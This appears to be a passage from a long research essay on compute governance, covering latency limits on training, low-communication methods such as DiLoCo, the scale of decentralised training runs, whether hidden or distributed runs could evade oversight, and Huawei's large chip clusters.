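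Epoch AI shows how the latency limit arises. Researchers usually get the most from a given amount of compute by training a model of N parameters on about 20N tokens. With B tokens in a batch, that takes 20N/B steps. Each step passes through L layers forwards and backwards, with two multiplications per layer each way, so 4L multiplications have to happen one after another. If each takes at least a time t, the whole run takes at least 80 × N × L × t / B. Setting this equal to three months gives the largest possible model:

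N = (three months × B) / (80 × L × t)

With batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the model size N is about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model that size takes about 2×10^31 FLOP. Extra chips don't help, because each multiplication must wait for the previous one to finish.

Both figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They depend most on how large a batch can usefully be, since bigger batches mean fewer steps and more work to share out in each. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows slowly with the model. Other researchers had published a faster growth rate days before their paper, and using it raises the first limit from 2×10^28 to 3×10^30. Better hardware has less effect unless several things improve together. Joining every H100 at NVLink speed would raise the first limit to 4×10^29, and cutting all delays tenfold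 as well would raise it to 5×10^31. Cost may limit training sooner, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

Frontier runs have come closer to these limits since then. The largest known run in 2024 used about 5×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about ten times as much, which is a fortieth of the first limit. At Epoch AI's measured growth rate of 4.2 times a year, a run would reach that limit around the start of 2028, though undisclosed runs may reach it sooner. Scale-up domains have also grown from 8 chips to 72, which should raise the limit.

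A more basic change is to drop the assumption, behind both limits, that all the chips synchronise at every step. Methods that do this can cut the traffic between copies of a model enormously. They help less with latency, because each copy still has to take its own steps one after another.

### Training with fewer exchanges

The simplest low-communication method is local SGD, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for, for example, 100 steps before all the groups average their parameters. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to adjust a model after each batch.) The idea is decades old, and federated learning also uses it. If the groups averaged after every step, the result would be the same as ordinary data-parallel training. The longer they wait, the further the copies drift apart and the worse their average becomes.

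DiLoCo, which a team at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces this problem by treating the merger as a training step of its own. One round works as follows:

1. Every group loads the same shared model.
2. Each group takes H "inner" steps on its own data, where H might be 30 or 500. It uses AdamW, a common optimiser that sets the size of each parameter's changes from its recent history.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. This difference is its "outer gradient", a summary of everything it learned in the round.
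4. The groups exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. An "outer" optimiser applies the average to the shared model with momentum, which means that it also carries on some way in the direction of earlier rounds.
6. The groups load the result and continue, keeping their own AdamW histories.

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so Local SGD would set the parameter to 0.92. If earlier rounds had also lowered it, DiLoCo's momentum could move it further, perhaps to 0.90. The DeepMind team found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

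DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but whenever the groups communicate, they send the whole model at once and wait for it to arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments and send them at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, the groups exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit, and blend it into their own copy when it arrives a few steps later. They also send each number in 4 bits. In the paper's simulation, a 100-billion-parameter model needed a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep its chips busy 95% of the time, compared with 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. Larger models can use slower links, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for sending. The training experiments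 were smaller than the simulation, with two groups and at most 4 billion parameters.

The overlap can make training unstable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test of it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was not divided into fragments. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Dividing the model into fragments apparently keeps training stable as well as smoothing the traffic.

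Each group can compress its messages by sending fewer bits per number (quantisation) or by sending only the largest changes or a random selection (sparsification). Both methods discard information, and small changes can disappear completely if rounding always turns them into zero. Error feedback prevents this by having each group store the difference between what it calculated and what it sent, then add it to the next message. If a parameter should change by 0.3 each round and the group can send only whole numbers, rounding alone would send zero forever. With error feedback, the group sends zero in the first round and carries forward 0.3, which makes the second round's total 0.6. It rounds this to 1, sends it and carries forward −0.4. Over many rounds the total sent comes out right, though the changes arrive late.

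All the methods so far require each group to hold a complete model. Pipeline methods for slow links avoid this by giving each participant only a few layers. Doubling a model's width doubles the activations that participants send but quadruples the calculation they do in between, so larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication. The developers of SWARM, one such system, call this the square-cube law. Pluralis, Alexander Long's company, also compresses the activations up to a hundredfold by restricting them to a small set of directions. It has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way, according to Epoch AI.

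Slow links limit reinforcement learning even less, because the chips that generate attempts can use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every group wait for the slowest, which wastes a lot of time in a large cluster, where some chip is nearly always broken. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version in which each group, or "learner", works at its own pace. A central program running on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready. It needs only one learner to proceed, but waits briefly for others if that won't delay any learner. It then updates the fragment, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text, and sends it back. A learner that has been down for a long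 time copies the current model from another learner and rejoins.

The team tested this by simulating chip failures in huge clusters while training on roughly a thousand real chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary data-parallel training would do useful work only 58% of the time, even if it could drop broken chips and continue. Training with eight learners would do useful work 88% of the time. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with these simulated failures scored about the same under both methods, 69.8 against 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 against 59.4 on image tests.

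In another experiment, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners physically spread over four regions of the United States. Training ran about as fast as when all eight were in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth, but the result still shows that a developer can do without the extra bandwidth, at least at this size. In a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model training across eight data centres, with one-second steps and 4-bit messages, Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second to keep the chips 95% busy, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

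Four bits seem close to the minimum for plain rounding. In a 2-billion-parameter model, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.09%. Two bits raised it by 32% and one bit by 83%, which ruined the model. More elaborate compression might do better.

Ball had asked whether one run could use different kinds of chip, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* partly answers this. Four learners used one type of Google TPU and four used another, and the slowest were 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. The run wasted no time and produced a model about as good as one from a run in which every learner waited for the others. Two TPU types from the same company are an easy case, though. Learners can also join partway through. Starting with four and adding twelve more for half of the computation cut the training time by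 38%. Anyone metering such a run would need records of which chips took part and when, because a single chip count would be wrong for most of it.

On text tests, the eight-learner models matched ordinary ones at 5 and 9 billion parameters. On image tests, they averaged 2.1 points lower at 5 billion and 0.9 lower at 9 billion, a little worse than the team's word "comparable" suggests. With a trillion training tokens, the 5-billion-parameter models matched ordinary ones on both kinds of test, so longer training may close the gap. The learners exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps, far more often than the once every 500 steps assumed in the most optimistic calculations about slow links.

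### A 671-billion-parameter model on a home connection

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Suppose participants tried to train it by ordinary data parallelism over home internet lines with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter at every step:

2 × 671×10^9 × 32 bits / (60×10^6 bits per second) ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

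DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates at the largest batch size. If communication took just over 8 days per update, it would take about 5,000 years in total. Low-communication methods would reduce this time.

| Method | Number of exchanges | Time per exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8.3 days | about 5,300 years (Epoch AI rounds to 5,000) |
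| Every 500 steps, 32 bits | 470 | 8.3 days | 10.7 years |
| Every 500 steps, 4 bits | 470 | 1 day | 1.3 years |

Sixteen months is still too long for most developers, but the exchanges would take about 100 days on a line running at 300 megabits per second, and about a month at one gigabit per second. If the chips kept training while they sent data, as in Streaming DiLoCo, most of that time would not delay training.

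Memory is then a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Each participant needs to hold the whole model plus AdamW's two running averages per parameter. At 32 bits, that takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 terabytes in total. This would fill roughly 100 H100s, which cost about $3.4 million at $34,000 each. Lower precision would reduce the memory needed, but not enough to fit on one home computer. Anyone who can afford such a cluster can also afford a better connection than a household's, so assuming a 60-megabit line overstates the difficulty for a serious developer. The memory requirement is also why Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. Pipeline methods would weaken such a cap, because they don't require any participant to hold the full model.

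Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training a model of the same size and design over links between data centres. Ordinary data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needed 1.7, before any compression or overlap. A business can lease the lower capacity on existing cables. Heim and Pilz's argument that hidden sites would need conspicuous new fibre therefore holds for ordinary training but looks weak for DiLoCo, provided that DiLoCo preserves the model's quality.

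### What splitting a run costs in quality

Charles and colleagues measured this penalty more thoroughly than anyone else in this literature. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 or 8 copies ("replicas") of each model that merged every 30 steps. At each size they tried many combinations of settings and kept the best. They then used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, with up to 4 replicas.

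More replicas generally gave worse models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. With 8 replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. With 2 replicas, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. The narrowing may be levelling off, since with 4 replicas the gap was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% again at 10 billion, though the team did not tune the two largest models individually.

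Small differences in loss matter because loss falls slowly as compute increases. In the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted, offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute. Epoch AI interprets their results to mean that going from 1 replica to 8 is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in replicas multiplied the compute required by another 1.5, training with 10,000 replicas would take about six times as much compute as a centralised run.

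The fitted trend gives somewhat higher figures. It makes loss proportional to N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116, where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. To offset the effect of M, the model has to be M^0.118 times larger. Training data grows in proportion to the model, so compute grows by the square of that factor, M^0.236, which is 1.6 for 8 replicas and about 9 for 10,000. The measured gap in loss between 1 and 8 replicas in the 2.4-billion-parameter model is smaller, equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 in compute.

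These numbers are weak evidence about training with 10,000 replicas, which is 1,250 times the largest number tested. The runs were also small: the largest with 8 replicas used about 7×10^20 FLOP, and the largest overall used about 1.2×10^22, roughly a forty-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute. The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Charles and colleagues tried four formulas, and the simple one above was the worst at predicting held-out results. The best one puts the number of replicas in the exponent of model size. Extended to 10,000 replicas, it absurdly implies that larger models would do worse than small ones, so a good fit at 1 to 8 replicas doesn't make a formula reliable beyond that range.

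Training may suffer when there are many replicas. The Google team behind Decoupled DiLoCo found that the replicas' outer gradients point in almost unrelated directions. Averaging M such gradients of equal length gives a result shorter by a factor of the square root of M, so 8 replicas keep about 35% of the length and 10,000 keep 1%. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) likewise treats poorer merging as a consequence of DiLoCo's reduced communication. The Google team repaired some of the damage by averaging the gradients' lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 replicas, this raised the model's average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6 and on text tests from 52.7 to 54.5.

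Batch size also limits how many replicas can train together efficiently. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows only as about the cube root of the number of replicas, so each replica's share shrinks as more join. With a total batch of 63 million tokens, each of 10,000 replicas would get about 6,300 tokens per step, too few to keep a hundred chips working efficiently.

However, few plans for a hidden or distributed run need 10,000 replicas. If the developer in the earlier example, with 145,000 chips at ten sites, trained one replica per site, the run would take about 160 days instead of 100 at Epoch AI's rate. A company short of electricity would gladly accept that delay, and the Decoupled DiLoCo results suggest that it might be much shorter. If the developer instead split the chips into clusters of 100, just large enough to hold DeepSeek-V3, there would be 1,450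 replicas and the run would take about four times as long. It would then last over a year, by which time better algorithms might have made it pointless.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful test would compare ordinary training with DiLoCo on 8, 64 and 512 replicas, using the same total compute for each. Epoch AI's extrapolation predicts penalties of 1.5, 2.3 and 3.4 respectively. The replicas should merge every few hundred steps and send 4-bit updates, since researchers have mostly tested these two ways of reducing communication separately and on small models. Slow links make a run take longer, but they affect the model's quality only by changing when updates arrive, so the whole experiment could take place in one data centre with artificial delays.

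A run of 10^24 FLOP would be large enough to be informative, since it would use over 30 times the compute of the trillion-token model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A model suited to that budget has about 90 billion parameters, and one replica of it fits on 16 H100s. The 512-replica version would use about 8,200 chips for three and a half days at 40% utilisation. At $3.50 per chip-hour, the rental price that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used, all four runs would cost about $10 million. Repeating them with a tenth of the compute would cost another $1 million and show whether the penalty shrinks as models grow.

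If the penalty for 512 replicas were well below 3.4 and smaller in the larger model, clusters of a few hundred chips would deserve as much attention as Barnett gives them. If the penalty were 10 or more, a developer trying to hide a frontier run would do better to use a few big sites, the kind Heim and Pilz expect governments to find.

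## How large distributed and decentralised runs have become

No published run has come near 512 replicas. Covenant-72B, apparently the largest decentralised run completed so far, merged updates from at most 20 groups of chips. It used about 4.8×10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Large companies train much bigger models across their own data centres but publish little about how, so most of the evidence comes from start-ups.

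### Language models trained over the internet

The FLOP figures in this table follow the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Work and exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 38 minutes, then 2–8 minutes |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved participants | Small exchange every step |
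| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Up to 20 groups of 8 B200s | 20 minutes, then 70 seconds |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7×10^20 | 48 A100s | 100 minutes, then 22 minutes |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Continuous |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days, using DiLoCo with an exchange every 100 steps. Thirty companies and individuals contributed servers. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that when all the servers were in the United States, the median exchange took 103 seconds and the chips spent 96% of their time computing. With servers in Europe and Asia as well, an exchange took nearly 8 minutes and the chips spent 83% of their time computing. The run coped with servers joining and leaving one at a time,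 but when 4 of 12 dropped out together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model. It scored 38% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, while Falcon-7B, a 2023 model trained in the ordinary way with almost the same compute, scored 26%. But Falcon-7B did better on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense. INTELLECT-1 had the advantage of newer training data, so roughly matching a 2023 model is not impressive. Epoch AI gives a fairer comparison with a model from the same period, rating INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model trained with a similar amount of compute.

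Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on MMLU. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24% for Consilience, no better than guessing, and 33% for INTELLECT-1. The Consilience model tested was only a checkpoint from its first run, and its low score could be due to the data or the settings rather than the slow links.

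Covenant-72B is much stronger. Covenant AI organised it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did, with about 17 contributing in a typical round. Each sent only its largest changes to the model, at 2 bits per number, which cut the traffic more than 146-fold. A participant with a download speed of 500 megabits per second and an upload speed of 110 could keep up. To deter cheats, a participant called a validator tested whether sampled updates lowered the model's loss, and chose which to merge.

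On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above two conventionally trained models of about its size, Meta's Llama 2 70B (65.6%) and LLM360's K2 (65.5%). By the same formula, Llama 2 70B used about 75% more compute than Covenant-72B, and K2 about 15% more. Covenant-72B scored lower than both on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Its chat version solved 64% of a set of school maths problems, against 79% for K2's chat version. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of decentralisation. Still, these scores make a large penalty from slow links unlikely. However, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

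Anyone could join Covenant-72B, but few could afford the hardware. Each participant held a full copy of the model, which required at least eight B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. According to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, renting them costs about $50 an hour. These are data-centre servers, and a government could ask cloud companies who was renting them.

### Runs on smaller machines

Pluralis's pipeline method requires much less of each machine. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which the method trained models with billions of parameters on low-end GPUs connected by links as slow as 80 megabits per second. Pluralis then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model in a public run with more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

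*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes the company's next public run, Pluralis-8B. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, and training continued throughout. The run achieved 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a centralised run on H100s would have. Its loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run, which is a more direct test of quality than comparing its benchmark scores with those of other companies' models.

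Pluralis showed that strangers with gaming hardware can train a model together, but the total compute was small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, which for a model of this size comes to 9×10^15 FLOP per second. About 22 H100s running at 40% utilisation, few enough to fit in one office server room, would do the same work.

Orion-100B, from the start-up Macrocosmos, has the most parameters of these models but the least training. Macrocosmos rented 48 machines with one A100 each, in five American data centres, and divided three copies of the model among them. Cruz reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of training on chips in one place. Macrocosmos stopped after two days to save money, having trained on about 1.1 billion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would normally be trained on about 2 trillion, which would take seven years at Orion's 9,000 tokens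 a second. Since one company rented all the chips, this run was also distributed rather than decentralised. The run matters to oversight mainly because each machine needed only one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so Barnett's memory cap would have to be very low to prevent this kind of training.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes a plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the network that produced Covenant-72B. Training such a model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2×10^26 FLOP, 250 times as much as Covenant-72B, if it used all its parameters for every token. It would take less if the model used only some of them for each token.

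One donor can currently supply more compute than any of these networks has gathered. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena announced an open project running on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, and its training on 18 trillion tokens was due to finish on 1 December. The full run would take about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

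### The central parts of decentralised networks

All of the internet runs are still partly centralised. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through online storage from a single company, Cloudflare, and relied on a validator to choose which updates to use. Templar's *checkpoint one*, an earlier progress report from the same team, lists unstable validators among its difficulties. The validator with the largest stake also stored the copies of the model that participants needed if they joined late.

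A single program, the Authorizer, admits each machine to the Pluralis network and assigns it a part of the model, and Pluralis hosts the services that save and monitor the run, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the network. Nobody has yet built the network with no owner that worries Long. A court order to Cloudflare or Pluralis would probably have interrupted either run, though the participants might have found a replacement for Cloudflare.

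### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Because reinforcement learning tolerates slow links well, decentralised developers have a better chance with it. Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that it released in 2025. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe three kinds of machine:

- *Workers*, which anyone could contribute, downloaded a recent copy of the model and generated attempts at maths and programming problems.
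- *Validators*, run by trusted operators, checked that the workers had used the right model and had not cut their answers short. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and they could check a random sample.
- *Training machines*, also in trusted hands, used the verified attempts to update the model and sent the new version out through relay servers.

More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, and the workers used four times as much compute as the training machines. Part of the reason is that the workers had to generate more attempts whenever the system discarded a set that gave the model nothing to learn from, such as one where every attempt at a problem earned the same score.

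With that ratio, only a fifth of the compute has to be at the central site. Suppose a developer spent 5×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, a tenth of Grok 4's total. At the speed and utilisation assumed in the earlier 100-day example, the central site would need about 2,900 chips and the other 11,600 could be anywhere. The developer would probably need more workers than that, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. A site of 2,900 H100s draws about 4 megawatts and is far less conspicuous than one drawing the 200 megawatts of the full training run.

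It is doubtful that INTELLECT-2 learned much. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing open model, and reported an improvement, but Kryś and colleagues cite later benchmarking in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse. They could not tell whether the cause was decentralisation or a more general problem with reinforcement learning methods. Prime Intellect trained the successor model, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

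The dependence on QwQ-32B also makes the design less useful to someone avoiding oversight. Reinforcement learning improves a model that somebody has already trained, usually in a large data centre. A secret developer would first need a strong base model, and the easiest way to get one is to download it. Decentralised reinforcement learning therefore becomes more worrying as open models improve, even if decentralised pretraining (training a base model from scratch) makes no progress.

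### What large companies do across their own sites

Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. Kryś and colleagues note that neither company has disclosed how far apart the sites were. If the sites were close together and linked by dedicated fibre, the chips could have combined their results at every training step. These two models therefore show that companies can train frontier models across more than one site, but not that they can do so over slow links. Google's 12-billion-parameter model, trained with learners in four American regions, is better evidence about distance, though at a far smaller scale.

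The companies also have far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3×10^20 FLOP per second in training. At that rate, it could repeat Covenant-72B's entire training run in under half an hour. Companies are now linking sites like this, and Epoch AI has worked out in theory how one might spread a 10-gigawatt run across many of them. These companies can also use any improvement in low-communication training that helps volunteers, so better methods alone will not close the gap.

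### How much compute a network could gather

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had recently grown 5-fold a year. The largest decentralised runs then used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink 4-fold each year and close in about five years (Epoch says five and a half).

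Epoch also estimated that the largest active network, which was then training Covenant-72B, delivered 9×10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than the Atlanta data centre. That speed looks about ten times too high. With Lidin and colleagues' settings, 17 participants would process about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, or 7×10^16 FLOP per second. At that speed the run would take about 80 days, which fits a run that was under way in December and finished by March. At Epoch's figure it would have taken six days. Epoch's own statement that existing networks could grow 30-fold before they matched the volunteer project Folding@home also implies about 8×10^16 FLOP per second. The gap was therefore probably closer to 4,000-fold than 300-fold.

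Epoch AI uses Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, as its lower comparison for how large a network might grow. A network that sustained Folding@home's peak of 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second for 100 days could complete a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP, similar to GPT-4's. Kryś and colleagues count 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors at the peak, with the GPUs providing about 94% of the computing power. They warn that the total doesn't translate directly to AI, a very different workload. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate simulations, whereas machines that train a model have to combine their results. A network as efficient as Pluralis-8B would lose about a third of its output. Enthusiasm like that of the 2020 peak might also not last 100 days.

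Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8×10^12 FLOP per second each, and today's gaming cards are many times faster at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. Matching Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs with today's cards could therefore supply much more compute than Epoch's estimate. But Pluralis attracted only 1,700 GPUs to its larger public run, and training a company's language model may appeal to fewer volunteers than medical research did.

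For its upper comparison, Epoch estimated that the Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of infrastructure, by multiplying the network's computing rate by a mining company's construction cost per unit. The same money would buy an AI site of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Like Long's comparison, this one only indicates how much money a network without a central owner can attract. According to Jaghouar and colleagues' account of INTELLECT-1, Bitcoin took 12 years to pass 10 gigawatts. Mining is also a simpler business than decentralised training. The Bitcoin network automatically pays miners for work that anyone can check almost instantly, while a training network has to check much more complicated work and eventually find customers for the model.

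At $50 an hour for each participant, Covenant-72B's 80 days of training would have cost about $1.6 million. Matching Grok 4's compute at the same price would cost about $1.7 billion. The $145 million that decentralised AI start-ups had raised by mid-2025 would buy about 4×10^25 FLOP if they spent all of it on chips. Money on the scale of Bitcoin would be enough, but much of it would come from firms like the one in Epoch's calculation, a listed company that reports its construction costs to the US securities regulator. A network built by such firms would not be hard to find.

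Idle chips are a third possible source. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. In about 100 days, one per cent of them could do as much computation as Grok 4's training run, ignoring any loss from slow links. Nobody knows how many sit idle for long periods, and most belong to companies that could rent them out or use them for their own models, so a decentralised network would have to offer these companies more than those uses are worth to them. Using idle chips is the most plausible way for decentralised training to grow suddenly, for instance if demand for AI fell and left cloud companies with chips they could not rent out.

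### The gap at the end of 2026

Decentralised training has grown more slowly than Epoch's figure of 20-fold a year. The record for training compute grew eightfold from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about 4.7-fold a year. If Covenant-72B still holds the record, the average over the two years to November 2026 is 2.8-fold a year. Growth at Epoch's rate from INTELLECT-1 would have required a run of about 2.4×10^25 FLOP by then. Even Marin, with its donated cluster, is at a tenth of that.

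The gap between Covenant-72B and Grok 4 is still about 1,000-fold, but Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If frontier runs have since grown 4.2- to 5-fold a year, the largest now use around 4×10^27 to 5×10^27 FLOP, and the gap is 8,000- to 10,000-fold. To close a 10,000-fold gap by the end of 2030, decentralised runs would have to grow about 50-fold a year while frontier runs grew 5-fold.

Even 20-fold growth a year could not last long enough for decentralised runs to catch up with the frontier. Epoch's comparisons suggest that these runs could grow between 50- and 5,000-fold. Epoch suggests this leaves room for three to six years of rapid growth, but at 20-fold a year, runs would reach the lower limit in about 16 months and the higher one in under three years. Sevilla's view that decentralised developers will not reach the frontier this decade looks more likely to be right now than when he published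 it.

A fixed compute threshold is much easier for decentralised runs to reach than the frontier. SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 210 times Covenant-72B's training compute. Decentralised runs would reach it in under two years if their compute grew 20-fold a year, or in about three and a half years at 4.7-fold. A 100-day run of that size would need the equivalent of about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

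Better algorithms shorten the wait for a given level of capability. If they cut the compute required threefold each year, the time in years until a decentralised run can match Grok 4 is roughly ln(1,000) / ln(3 × yearly growth in compute). That gives 1.7 years at 20-fold growth, 2.6 years at 4.7-fold and 6.3 years with no growth. These estimates are optimistic for the networks because they ignore the penalty for slow links and assume that frontier companies' best methods become public. If the methods stay secret, volunteers will have to rediscover them or wait for someone to release a model that uses them.

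## Many weaker chips in place of fewer fast ones

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, is the main real case of a chip maker using more chips to make up for slower ones. It joins them over very fast links, unlike volunteer networks, which join weak machines over slow ones. US export controls bar Huawei from having advanced chips made at TSMC, so it depends on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI puts the 4-bit speed of the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, at 2×10^15 operations per second. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast, at 13.5×10^15. Even Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is about twice as fast as the Ascend 950 at 8 bits.

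### Joining 384 chips, then 8,192

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of the company's earlier Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up domain, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's NVL72. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, describe a system of 16 racks, of which 12 hold 32 chips each and 4 hold the switches that route data between them. Each 910C is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but there are over five times as many of them, so the whole system is almost twice as fast as an NVL72. It also draws 4.1 times as much power, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Since an NVL72 is a single rack, Huawei needs about nine times as many racks for the same computing power.

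Any CloudMatrix chip can send data to any other at its full 400 gigabytes per second, even when all the chips are sending at once. Such a network, called non-blocking, has to handle the worst case, in which every chip in one half of the system sends to a chip in the other half. The links between the halves then carry 192 × 400 gigabytes, or about 77 terabytes, per second. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals far, so Huawei connects the racks with optical fibre. The system needs 6,912 transceivers, devices that turn electrical signals into light and back, or 18 for each chip. Nvidia announced a 256-chip system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production because of its cost, power use and unreliability.

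The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei plans to ship in the last quarter of 2026, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950s that can each send 1 terabyte per second. A non-blocking network for it would have to carry 4,096 terabytes per second between one half of the chips and the other, 53 times as much as in CloudMatrix. At CloudMatrix's ratio of transceivers to bandwidth, that would take about 370,000 transceivers, plus more for the extra layers of switches that a network of that size needs. Huawei instead connects the chips in a hierarchy, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and 8 pods joined by a further layer of switches.

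Neighbouring chips in a SuperPoD have short, fast connections. Data for a distant chip passes through several shared links and may have to wait at any of them. Epoch AI points out that a chip can feed data into the network at 1 terabyte per second, but the data is not guaranteed to arrive that fast. Huawei has not published the capacity across the middle of the network, so outsiders can't calculate how much slower the distant connections are.

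How much this matters depends on how engineers divide the work. They can keep tensor parallelism, which requires constant exchanges between chips, inside a 64-chip rack and send only less frequent traffic between pods. A rack of that size is nearly as large as Nvidia's whole domain. Large pods may also suit models with many experts, because each chip then has to hold fewer of them. But software has to manage all this, and Huawei's CANN is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia.

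Larger systems also break down more often. In its simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo, Google assumed that each chip fails once a year. At that rate, an 8,192-chip SuperPoD would have a failure about once an hour, and a 72-chip rack would have one about every five days.

### Fewer chips as well as weaker ones

Huawei puts more chips into each system than Nvidia does, but it makes far fewer chips overall. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 against 23 million. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's range. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips a year, in its present mix, to match Nvidia's total computing power.

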